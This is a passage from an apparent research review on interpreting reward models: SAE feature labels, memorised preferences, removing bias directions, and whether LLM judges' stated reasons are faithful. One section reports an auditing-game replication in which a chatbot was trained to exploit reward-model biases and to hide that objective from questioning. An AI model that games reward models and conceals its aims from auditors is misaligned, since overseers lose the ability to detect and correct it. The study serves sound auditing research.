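| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features clearly identified pairs that matter for safety. Swapping the labels on only 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1% and hardly affected general chat. Removing pairs that the features marked as unhelpful for safety had a much smaller effect. With 4% of the pairs removed, safety accuracy reached 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after random removal.

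As with Movva and colleagues' swapped refusal labels, these results show that the labels on the selected pairs strongly affect what a new model learns, but not that the original model relied on the 32 features. The ranking formula doesn't include the model's score, so a feature could rank first even if deleting it would change nothing. The comparison methods also weren't designed to find safety pairs. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same pairs.

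### What the names leave out

Shi and colleagues' highest-ranked feature, 1472, has a misleading name. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its total strength was at least 3.9 times as high in preferred responses as in rejected ones (s = 0.59), although a developer who read only the description would expect the opposite. The description gives a plausible topic but the wrong attitude towards it, perhaps because the feature responds to any discussion of harmful material, including answers that explain why something is harmful.

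Some of the names in Zhang and colleagues' model also fit their examples poorly. Feature 60427 is called "Ethical considerations", and GPT-4o found no clear exceptions among its examples, although one of the examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The examples for "Derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases, which may be suspicious but isn't offensive. A sentence about making code reusable appears as an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". A sentence can activate several features, so the two listings are consistent, but we can't tell from this example which name belongs to which feature.

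GPT-4o based each name on a small sample of texts, and a few texts usually have many things in common. "Ethical considerations" may be the best summary of a sample that also contains many polite offers of help. If the model actually gives higher scores for those offers, the sum is still exact, but a developer who reads the name will misunderstand the sum.

Names that people choose in advance can be wrong in the same way. Nadaf compared activations for contrasting texts to find a direction for "confidence" and another for "hedging", then added each to the Skywork model's activations. Both raised the score, by 0.77 and 0.71 per unit, although we would expect them to have opposite effects. The two directions may have captured something else that the texts had in common, such as length. In a separate test with only two pairs of texts, the same model gave lower scores to confident wording.

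Choosing features by how well they separate good texts from bad ones doesn't solve this problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward passages of reasoning from a language model's training. The features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, while an SAE trained without the rewards scored 0.01. But the features mostly detected whether a solution looked complete, not how good the reasoning was. A name such as "sound reasoning" might still have fitted the examples, since complete solutions tended to get higher rewards. Cutting the last lines from a sound solution would test that name. A feature for reasoning should stay active in the remaining steps, while a feature for completeness should become much weaker.

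## Preferences that named features miss

A list of correctly named features can still leave out much of what a reward model prefers. The SAE features that Movva and colleagues found recover about 67% of a reward model's gain over chance at predicting human choices, but this figure doesn't show what makes up the rest. Part of it may come from comparisons that the model has memorised. A model may also respond to something that no single internal feature represents, or have a preference that nobody thought to look for.

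### Memorised comparisons

Suppose one user preferred "Yes." to a careful three-paragraph answer. A reward model trained on this comparison may give "Yes." the higher score, although it scores the longer answer higher in every similar case. An explanation in terms of length, accuracy or tone will get this pair wrong, because the preference comes from this particular pair being in the training data.

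Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this effect as counterfactual memorisation. For each pair of responses, it is

memorisation = mean P(preferred beats rejected) with the pair in the training data − mean P(preferred beats rejected) without it,

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. If models trained on the "Yes." pair give an average of 0.9 and models trained without it give 0.3, its memorisation is 0.6. A pair with 0.9 in both cases has a memorisation of 0, because models get it right without having seen it. A pair with 0.4 in both cases also scores 0, so Verhoeven and colleagues report the two averages as well as the difference.

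They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters 25 times on PRISM and 25 times on the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 runs. They held out whole users, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from that person's other choices. They trained for three passes through the data, although the models were most accurate on new pairs after one. The models therefore probably memorised more than a reward model that a developer would choose to use.

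Most pairs needed little memorisation. To find out which ones did, Verhoeven and colleagues marked every response for 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and refusal, and added what the datasets record about the users, their ratings and the chatbots. A small network then predicted each pair's held-out probability and memorisation from these features. It explained 52% of the variance in held-out probability for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment, but only 39% and 33% of the variance in memorisation. Some of the remainder must be noise, since each held-out average comes from only five models. But even this long list of features, which includes facts that nobody could infer from the text, leaves much of the variance unexplained.

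In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 chatbots had written each response. The reward models generally gave higher scores to the chatbots that users liked best. When a user preferred a less popular chatbot's answer, the reward models did badly on the pair unless it was in their training data. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they must have relied on features of the writing. These may be a mixture of many small habits that has no short name.

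The results for Community Alignment are harder to interpret. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. They conclude that the reward models memorised this trait, which the models could only have inferred from the users' prompts and preferences. A simpler explanation is that the second group may have had different tastes or made less consistent choices. A model would then have to memorise their comparisons without recognising the group. Either way, the result depends on some feature of these comparisons that nobody has named.

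Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. Ideally, a model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the subtle ones. Instead, the pairs on which users had strong preferences gained most from being in the training data. For PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may have produced some of this effect. But the pattern was similar for Community Alignment, where the objective didn't include preference strength and the researchers estimated it from comparisons that several people had judged.

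The reward models learned some general rules, such as favouring longer answers and answers that comply with the request, and then memorised many of the exceptions. Testing a named feature on the training data can therefore mislead, because the memorised exceptions make the preference for length look weaker there than it is on new responses.

#### Trouble repeating an earlier result

Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features from Movva and colleagues' SAE analysis on the same two datasets. They mainly used Llama embeddings instead of OpenAI's, but trying other embeddings and settings didn't solve the problem. Many of the SAE's features overlapped so much that their descriptions were nearly identical. To get more distinct features, they added a second training objective, which favoured features that also predicted how well a pair was memorised and how well the models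 generalised to it.

Even then, the six best-fitting descriptions for Community Alignment all concern whether a response uses structured lists or continuous prose. One familiar feature, an emphasis on sustainability, did reappear. The broad findings may therefore be sound, but the features researchers find in a dataset seem to depend a good deal on how they look for them. If so, the share of preferences those features explain also depends on the search method.

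### Biases that one direction does not capture

If a reward model has a bias towards long answers, a direction in its activations may represent length, and removing that direction should remove the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this for several biases in five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second series, one built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and two on Qwen (8 billion and 0.6 billion). The other two are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant.

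To find the direction for length, they averaged the final vectors of long correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then replaced each final vector h with h − (p · h)p, which has no component along p. For a reward model with the usual output layer, r = w · h + b, the new score is

r' = r − (p · h)(w · p).

The second factor is the same for every response, so the operation subtracts a fixed multiple of one measurement of the response, p · h, from the score. This can cancel a general preference for long answers, but it can't penalise length in one answer and not in another with the same p · h.

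Fein and colleagues used school maths problems for the length test. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
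|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model scored padded answers so highly that it seemed to recognise correct answers, but without the length direction it did no better than chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of these models but had no significant effect on Skywork-Llama.

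A language model wrote the padded answers by rewriting the concise ones, so the direction could partly represent traces of rewriting. But the direction also worked on ordinary responses from RewardBench 2, where the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

Removing a direction for hedging worked even better. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the removal, the effect of adding the phrase ranged from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 1.8. Fein and colleagues also removed directions for the position of an answer in a list of options. This helped the DeBERTa model greatly and some of the others a little. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of Skywork-Llama's accuracy across positions was 7.6 points before the removal and 7.7 after.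 None of these removals lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 0.8 points.

#### Agreement and style

Fein and colleagues call biases towards length, hedging and position simple, and two others complex. One of the complex biases is sycophancy, which they test by adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is 112" to the user's question. With a wrong suggestion added, reward models preferred the user's answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they had answered correctly without one, depending on the model.

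They then removed a direction for agreement with the user. On BigBench, a varied collection of tasks, the larger Skywork-Qwen model followed wrong suggestions in 36.5% of cases before the removal and 16.0% after it. But on questions it got wrong by itself, it also followed fewer correct suggestions, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. We should expect this from the formula for r'. If p · h measures agreement, the removal changes the score by the same amount whether the response agrees with a wrong suggestion or a correct one.

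The other bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was according to ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure, to measure how typical the response was of that model in particular. The correlation with reward was weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This agrees with the PRISM results, where the writer of a response mattered more than any other feature. Neither study can rule out that a stronger chatbot's typical text is better, which would make part of the preference reasonable.

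#### How good the evidence for the split is

Fein and colleagues looked for evidence that the split reflects how reward models represent these features, not just whether one correction worked. They trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of activations, such as those for long and short answers, then removed the direction it used and trained another. If a single direction carries the information, the new classifier should do no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). The table gives the range across the five reward models.

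| Groups to separate | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Long and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with correct suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

These results support the split less clearly than Fein and colleagues suggest. For style, much as for position, the classifier separates the groups moderately well at first and hardly at all after one direction is removed. The highest value after removal, 0.77, is for length in the smallest Skywork model, although length is supposed to be simple.

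The last row isn't comparable with the others. For length, the classifier separates long answers from short ones, but for sycophancy it separates harmful agreement from helpful agreement. The equivalent test for length would separate useless padding from useful detail, which might be just as hard. Fein and colleagues take the low figures in the last row to mean that both kinds of agreement share a direction. "Agrees with the user" may therefore be an accurate name for a single internal feature, but the models seem to lack a simple feature for undeserved agreement.

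The split still helps developers see which biases are easy to correct. It also shows that finding the right direction and name for a feature may explain very little about a bias, if the bias lies in when the feature affects the model's judgement.

### Preferences nobody thought to test

A researcher who tests attributes one at a time has to think of them first, and a language model asked to propose attributes will usually suggest obvious ones. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem for one-word questions by scoring every possible token, a method that works for very short responses. "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" had about 128,000 possible answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji, computer code and words in many languages.

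The ten reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were among the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The smallest, built on Gemma, gives its highest scores mostly to the answers one would guess. "LOVE" scores 4.56, and "wonder", "HOPE" and "JOY" score almost as high. So does "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that every stranger has a life as full as one's own. Among the lowest-scoring answers, "blacks" scores −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31.

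A developer with a list of attributes such as clarity, harmlessness and length would probably not have looked for this. Many people find the plural noun offensive, so its low score could partly reflect its tone, but tone does not easily explain why "pathologist" has the same score. Christian and colleagues also found that longer answers scored consistently low when they referred to any of several groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If most training responses that mention a group are hateful ones that annotators rejected, a reward model could learn to penalise the mention as well as the hatred. A good test would be to score the same harmless sentence with different groups in it.

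The complete ranking also shows that preferences depend on how the question is worded. With the original prompt, the reward models' scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. Describing the models as "sensitive to positive words" would therefore be misleading for the negatively worded prompt.

Exhaustive scoring can also detect preferences that come from the pretrained model, which an analysis of the human labels would miss. The preferences that distinguished the Llama reward models from the Gemma ones are an example.

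Exhaustive scoring becomes impractical as answers get longer. With 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues had to use an optimiser that searches for high and low scores, which could miss some. Even for single words, the method produces a ranking but doesn't name the features behind it, so someone still has to read the list and notice what the words near the bottom have in common.

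### Planted preferences

Nobody has a complete list of any real reward model's preferences, so it is hard to measure what share of them a method misses. Researchers can instead plant preferences and check how many the method finds, as Wang and colleagues did with simple biases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a much more ambitious test, an auditing game in which four teams investigated a chatbot with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

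Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar chatbot from Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and released it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

1. The chatbot learned to predict synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations.
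2. It then learned to prefer responses that exploit these biases. The researchers left five of the biases out of this stage.
3. Finally, they trained it to hide its objective, using conversations in which another language model tried to make it confess.

After the second stage, the chatbot exploited the five omitted biases more often too. An auditor who had listed and perfectly named every bias from that stage would not have predicted this. The better explanation is that the chatbot had learned to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly.

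Questioning the chatbot revealed its objective before the third stage but almost never afterwards. In the original game, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" produced relevant information in 11.4% of samples. This method also stopped working in the replication.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's activations with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the altered chatbot or the synthetic documents. Among the 20 features with the highest total activation at the start of the chatbot's replies, they found that feature 30277 was active when the chatbot recommended a film, added a needless decimal place or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who relied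 on a name from the original model might have read "technical content" and dismissed the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

This chatbot is a policy, a model that writes responses, whereas a reward model only scores them. A reward model therefore can't refuse to answer questions about itself, and a researcher can get its score for any text, so the results about concealment don't carry over. The problem of misleading feature names probably does, because further training can also change what a feature in a reward model responds to. Many of a reward model's separate preferences could also plausibly have a common source. For example, a preference for the style of popular chatbots could show up as separate preferences for bold text, lists and a certain kind of opening sentence.

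The design of the game carries over most directly. Researchers could alter the labels in a preference dataset so that 50 chosen attributes make a response more likely to win, train a reward model on it, check that the model learned them, and give it to teams who haven't seen the list. A team that found 30 would score 60%. A fair test would need to include attributes that count only in certain contexts, because a preference for lists or bold text is too easy to guess. It would also need preferences the researchers can't put into words, which they could create by letting another network choose the labels. If philosophers are right that some evaluative concepts are shapeless, a test that plants only preferences with short descriptions will make any method of naming features look more complete than it is.

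## Reasons a judge gives for its own verdicts

An ordinary reward model returns only a number, so nobody can ask it why it prefers one answer to another. People can explain their judgements, and so can language models used as judges. Their reasons might reveal preferences that no researcher would have thought to test. But a judge can also give a sensible reason that had no influence on the verdict, which psychologists call rationalisation, and the explanation alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

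### The key in the barrel

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it but notices a taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Hume adds that the men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, though harder to prove. So a reason can be correct even when nobody can confirm it. The key found in the barrel is strong evidence that both men tasted something real, because they are unlikely to have guessed leather and iron. It is weaker evidence of why they judged the wine as they did. The first man might have noticed the leather but marked the wine down because it was too sweet. To test his stated reason, someone would have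 to give him the same wine from a barrel without a key. Each man also missed what the other noticed, so neither gave a complete account of the wine.

### Stockings, accents and a novel

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe experiments that compare people's stated reasons with what influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right. Nobody in either study mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

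People can also mistake an effect of their judgement for its cause. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold and rigid in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They said these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated his accent.

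In another experiment, 152 students read part of John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect as its readers reported.

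This last detail supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people name whatever seems a plausible cause of their judgements, rather than observing the real one. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is also plausible, and an outsider with the same general beliefs would identify those reasons about as accurately.

The experiments have some weaknesses, most of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Someone might also have liked two nightgowns for the reasons they gave and then chosen between them because of position, in which case their explanation was incomplete but not false. Nisbett and Wilson don't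 claim that people can never report their reasons accurately.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing what made the last pair seem better. This may vindicate introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which features a verdict depends on, because that is a question about causes. The distinction is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the written reasons that Movva and colleagues matched to features.

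### When asking for reasons changes the judgement

Asking for reasons can also affect the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who had to evaluate every course on every attribute.

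Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use. Evaluating many attributes may instead make the options seem more alike. As an example of the first effect, suppose a student likes a jam for its flavour but finds its texture easier to describe. When she has to think of reasons, she thinks about texture and lowers her rating because the jam is lumpy. Her stated reason is now accurate, because her rating depends on texture, but it wouldn't have been her reason if nobody had asked for one.

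A student's preference for a jam isn't necessarily worse because experts disagree with it, especially if the student is the one who will eat the jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons might give people better-informed attitudes, but argue that the change can do harm because people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. A developer who makes annotators write their reasons before choosing a response may therefore collect different preferences from one who asks for reasons afterwards, and it isn't obvious which set is better.

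### Misleading a language model judge

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, as judges of summaries. Most of the experiments used two summaries that one language model had written with the same content but different wording. The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program that extracts sentences. The labels gave no real information about quality, so a good judge would ignore them.

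They compared three procedures. In the simplest, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt also lists four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the texts, and then has to work out its scores and verdict from those notes alone. The table gives the range across the five judges.

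| Procedure | Ties without labels | Verdict changed after label reversal | Shift towards a padded summary | Explanations that fit the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | about 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Criteria in the prompt | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Notes before scores | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

For the third column, the judge gave a verdict with one set of labels and was then told that the labels were the wrong way round. With the first two procedures, it changed its verdict at least three quarters of the time, although neither summary had changed. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the labels, because a language model may change its answer after any second message. Repeating the original labels in the second message would show how often that happens.

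The last two columns come from a test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. A judge that moves towards the padded summary and praises its detail is probably rationalising, since the padding adds no information. Listing criteria in the prompt made this worse. In the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the judges may not have written any reasons before deciding, and a comparison with the jam study may not hold.

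Some of the paper's other figures are hard to interpret. With the simplest procedure, one arrangement of the labels moved verdicts only towards the summary that the labels favoured. Swapping the labels should have moved verdicts the other way, but it moved almost none. Perhaps any label pushed the judges towards the same summary. The measure also gives only the share of the movement that followed the labels, not how much movement there was, so a judge that changed one verdict in a thousand could get the maximum score.

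Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They report differences of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. Under their formula, the two explanations' embeddings would need a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6 to produce these values, which is very unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. Their measure of how often an explanation fits the labels is more useful. Mistral had the highest figure, about 0.43, but this means little without the figure for explanations written without labels. Tapwal and colleagues did not repeat the runs with other random seeds or report confidence intervals, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones.

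### Reasons written before the score

Judges that wrote notes first had the best results in every column, but this is partly because they declared so many ties. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie has few preferences that a label could reverse. A tie is the right verdict for two summaries with the same content, so a harder test would use pairs with a small but real difference in quality.

Some reward models similarly write an assessment of a response before they score it. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict, though it may still describe the cause correctly. An assessment written before the score can influence it. To check whether it does, a researcher could, for example, change "112 is wrong" to "112 is right" in the assessment and see whether the score rises.

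Even if a model's written assessment affects its score, the assessment may not name what the model responded to in the text. Suppose a reward model writes "this answer is thorough" about any response with a numbered list and gives it a high score. Deleting "thorough" from the assessment lowers the score, so the stated reason does affect the result. But adding a list to an empty answer also makes the model write "thorough". A researcher has to edit the response as well as the assessment to discover this.

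Training may not correct such mistakes. If a developer rewards the model only when its final verdict matches the human label, an unsound assessment that leads to the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one. The model could learn to write "thorough" before the score because doing so helps it predict the labels, which is also why an ordinary reward model learns to reward lists.

### Whether explanations help predict the next verdict

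If a stated reason is the real one, it should help others predict what the judge will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people described by a list of features, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained its answers. It also decided whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The related questions came from the same datasets, and most differed from the original in no more than two features.

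The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the percentage by which explanations reduce the error rate. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% cuts the error rate from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

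But some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. The second choice contradicts the stated principle, but both choices fit a preference for saving women. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

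A single pair like this could be due to chance, because each model answered each question only once and language models often vary their answers. To measure the effect of chance, Mayne and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall is therefore not due to randomness.

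The explanations seem to fail mostly because they describe the models' criteria badly, not because they conceal prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Of the seven tasks, the dilemmas about whom to spare are the closest to a value judgement, and their average gain was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. So the encouraging overall average may not apply to a judge that compares the kindness or tact of two answers.

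#### Explanations from another model

A good prediction doesn't require self-knowledge, because an outsider may be able to supply the same reasons, as with the students who hadn't read about the crib. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's |
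|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, but other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from plausible reasons that any capable model could give for the answer. Mayne and colleagues interpret the rest as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of this remaining advantage may come from the private reasoning that some models write before they answer, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

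A model might also have this advantage without observing itself. An unusual belief about heart disease could affect both its diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation would then be accurate for much the same reason that Nisbett and Wilson give for people's correct reports.

### Asking a model for weights that are known

A stated reason is much easier to check if the researchers decide in advance what the real reasons will be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −60, he prefers low ceilings. The models learned from 50 of each decision-maker's choices but never saw the weights.

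The researchers then had the model make new choices and used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). They also asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, in separate conversations so that it couldn't look back at its choices. The table shows the correlations between the weights it reported and the weights it used.

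| Reports compared with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used half the characters, and the test used the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

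These results suggest that stated reasons can be more than plausible stories. Since the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small, dark flat as a large, bright one, so his preference couldn't be guessed from general knowledge about flats. The original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher than 0.54 and 0.50, because the learned weights were estimated, with some error, from only 50 choices per character.

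Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, since learning the choices might also have taught them to describe the characters correctly. The further training may have partly taught them how to use the scale, for example that strongly negative weights are common. Neither possibility matters much to a developer who only wants accurate reports. It matters more that the researchers gave the models a list of the five relevant attributes. A judge of chatbot answers would have no such list, so it would have to identify for itself that triple spaces or an invented quotation had affected its verdict.

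### Treating a reason as a prediction

Together, these experiments suggest that a judge's reasons contain real information but are least reliable when the cause is something nobody would regard as a reason. Developers most need to know about those causes. They would already have guessed that a judge prefers correct answers, and its reasons will probably include that preference. But if a judge prefers whichever answer comes second, it may give an equally sensible explanation without mentioning order. Readers' approval of an explanation is also weak evidence of its accuracy, since the film viewers preferred summaries that were no more accurate than the alternatives.

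A developer can still treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the reason given for choosing answer A is that it gets 17 times 6 right, the developer can change the 102 in A to 112 and run the judge again. If the verdict is still A, either the stated reason had no effect or something else was enough to decide the verdict. Testing each reason on many pairs, with the answers in both orders, will usually show which.

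This procedure can test only the reasons that the judge states. If the judge leaves out the real cause, the developer must find it some other way. Nisbett and Wilson, for example, discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes.

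## When a feature explains a score without justifying it

A developer who knows what a score depends on still has to decide whether it should. Suppose two answers reach the same conclusion, one in 300 words and one in 100. The reward model scores the longer one 0.8 higher, and careful rewriting shows that it would add about 0.8 for any 200 extra words. Length then explains the difference in score, but it doesn't show which answer is better. The extra words may only repeat the first hundred, or they may set out steps that a beginner needs. If so, the longer answer should score higher, but the model would have scored it just as high if the extra words had been useless.

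### What the word "bias" adds

Researchers usually call such a preference a length bias. As with the numbered list in the arithmetic answer, experiments can show that a reward model relies on length but not whether length makes an answer better. So anyone who calls the reliance a bias adds their own value judgement.

Bias can be defined as a mismatch between the scores and another record, such as human votes or, for Wang and colleagues, a judge model's verdicts. This definition still requires a value judgement in choosing the record. Whether the two records match is a matter of fact, but a mismatch gives the developer a reason to change the reward model only if the other record is a better guide to good answers than the scores are.

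### Human labels as the standard

The usual choice is human labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features as ones that are not causally related to the labels, but it also treats length and sycophancy as irrelevant to the reward from the start. These positions conflict if annotators choose long answers because they are long, since length is then causally related to the labels and isn't spurious by that description.

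The training method follows the description rather than the examples. It splits the information in the model's final vector into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. Training makes that part predict the labels as well as possible while carrying little other information. A small extra network is trained to predict the labels from the other part, and the split is adjusted to make those predictions inaccurate. If length helps predict what annotators chose, this procedure should keep length in the part that determines the score, unless other features predict the choices equally well without it.

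Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, are more explicit about the standard. They prove that, under certain conditions, the spurious factors behind a text can be separated from the rest. If someone supplies an observable stand-in for what they consider spurious, such as length, every hidden factor statistically related to the stand-in counts as spurious. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so thoroughness would usually count as spurious too.

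When they have no stand-in, Ng and colleagues compare several annotators and keep only the factors that affect every annotator's choices. Suppose three people compare answers to arithmetic questions. All three like lists, but only two check the multiplication. The method would then keep lists and discard correctness. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every annotator responds to all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor influences them all. Ng and colleagues say these assumptions are necessary because nobody could distinguish a spurious factor that every annotator uses from a genuine one. So even a perfect analysis of the labels can't show that a preference for lists is a mistake if every annotator shares it.

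### Asking the standard for its reasons

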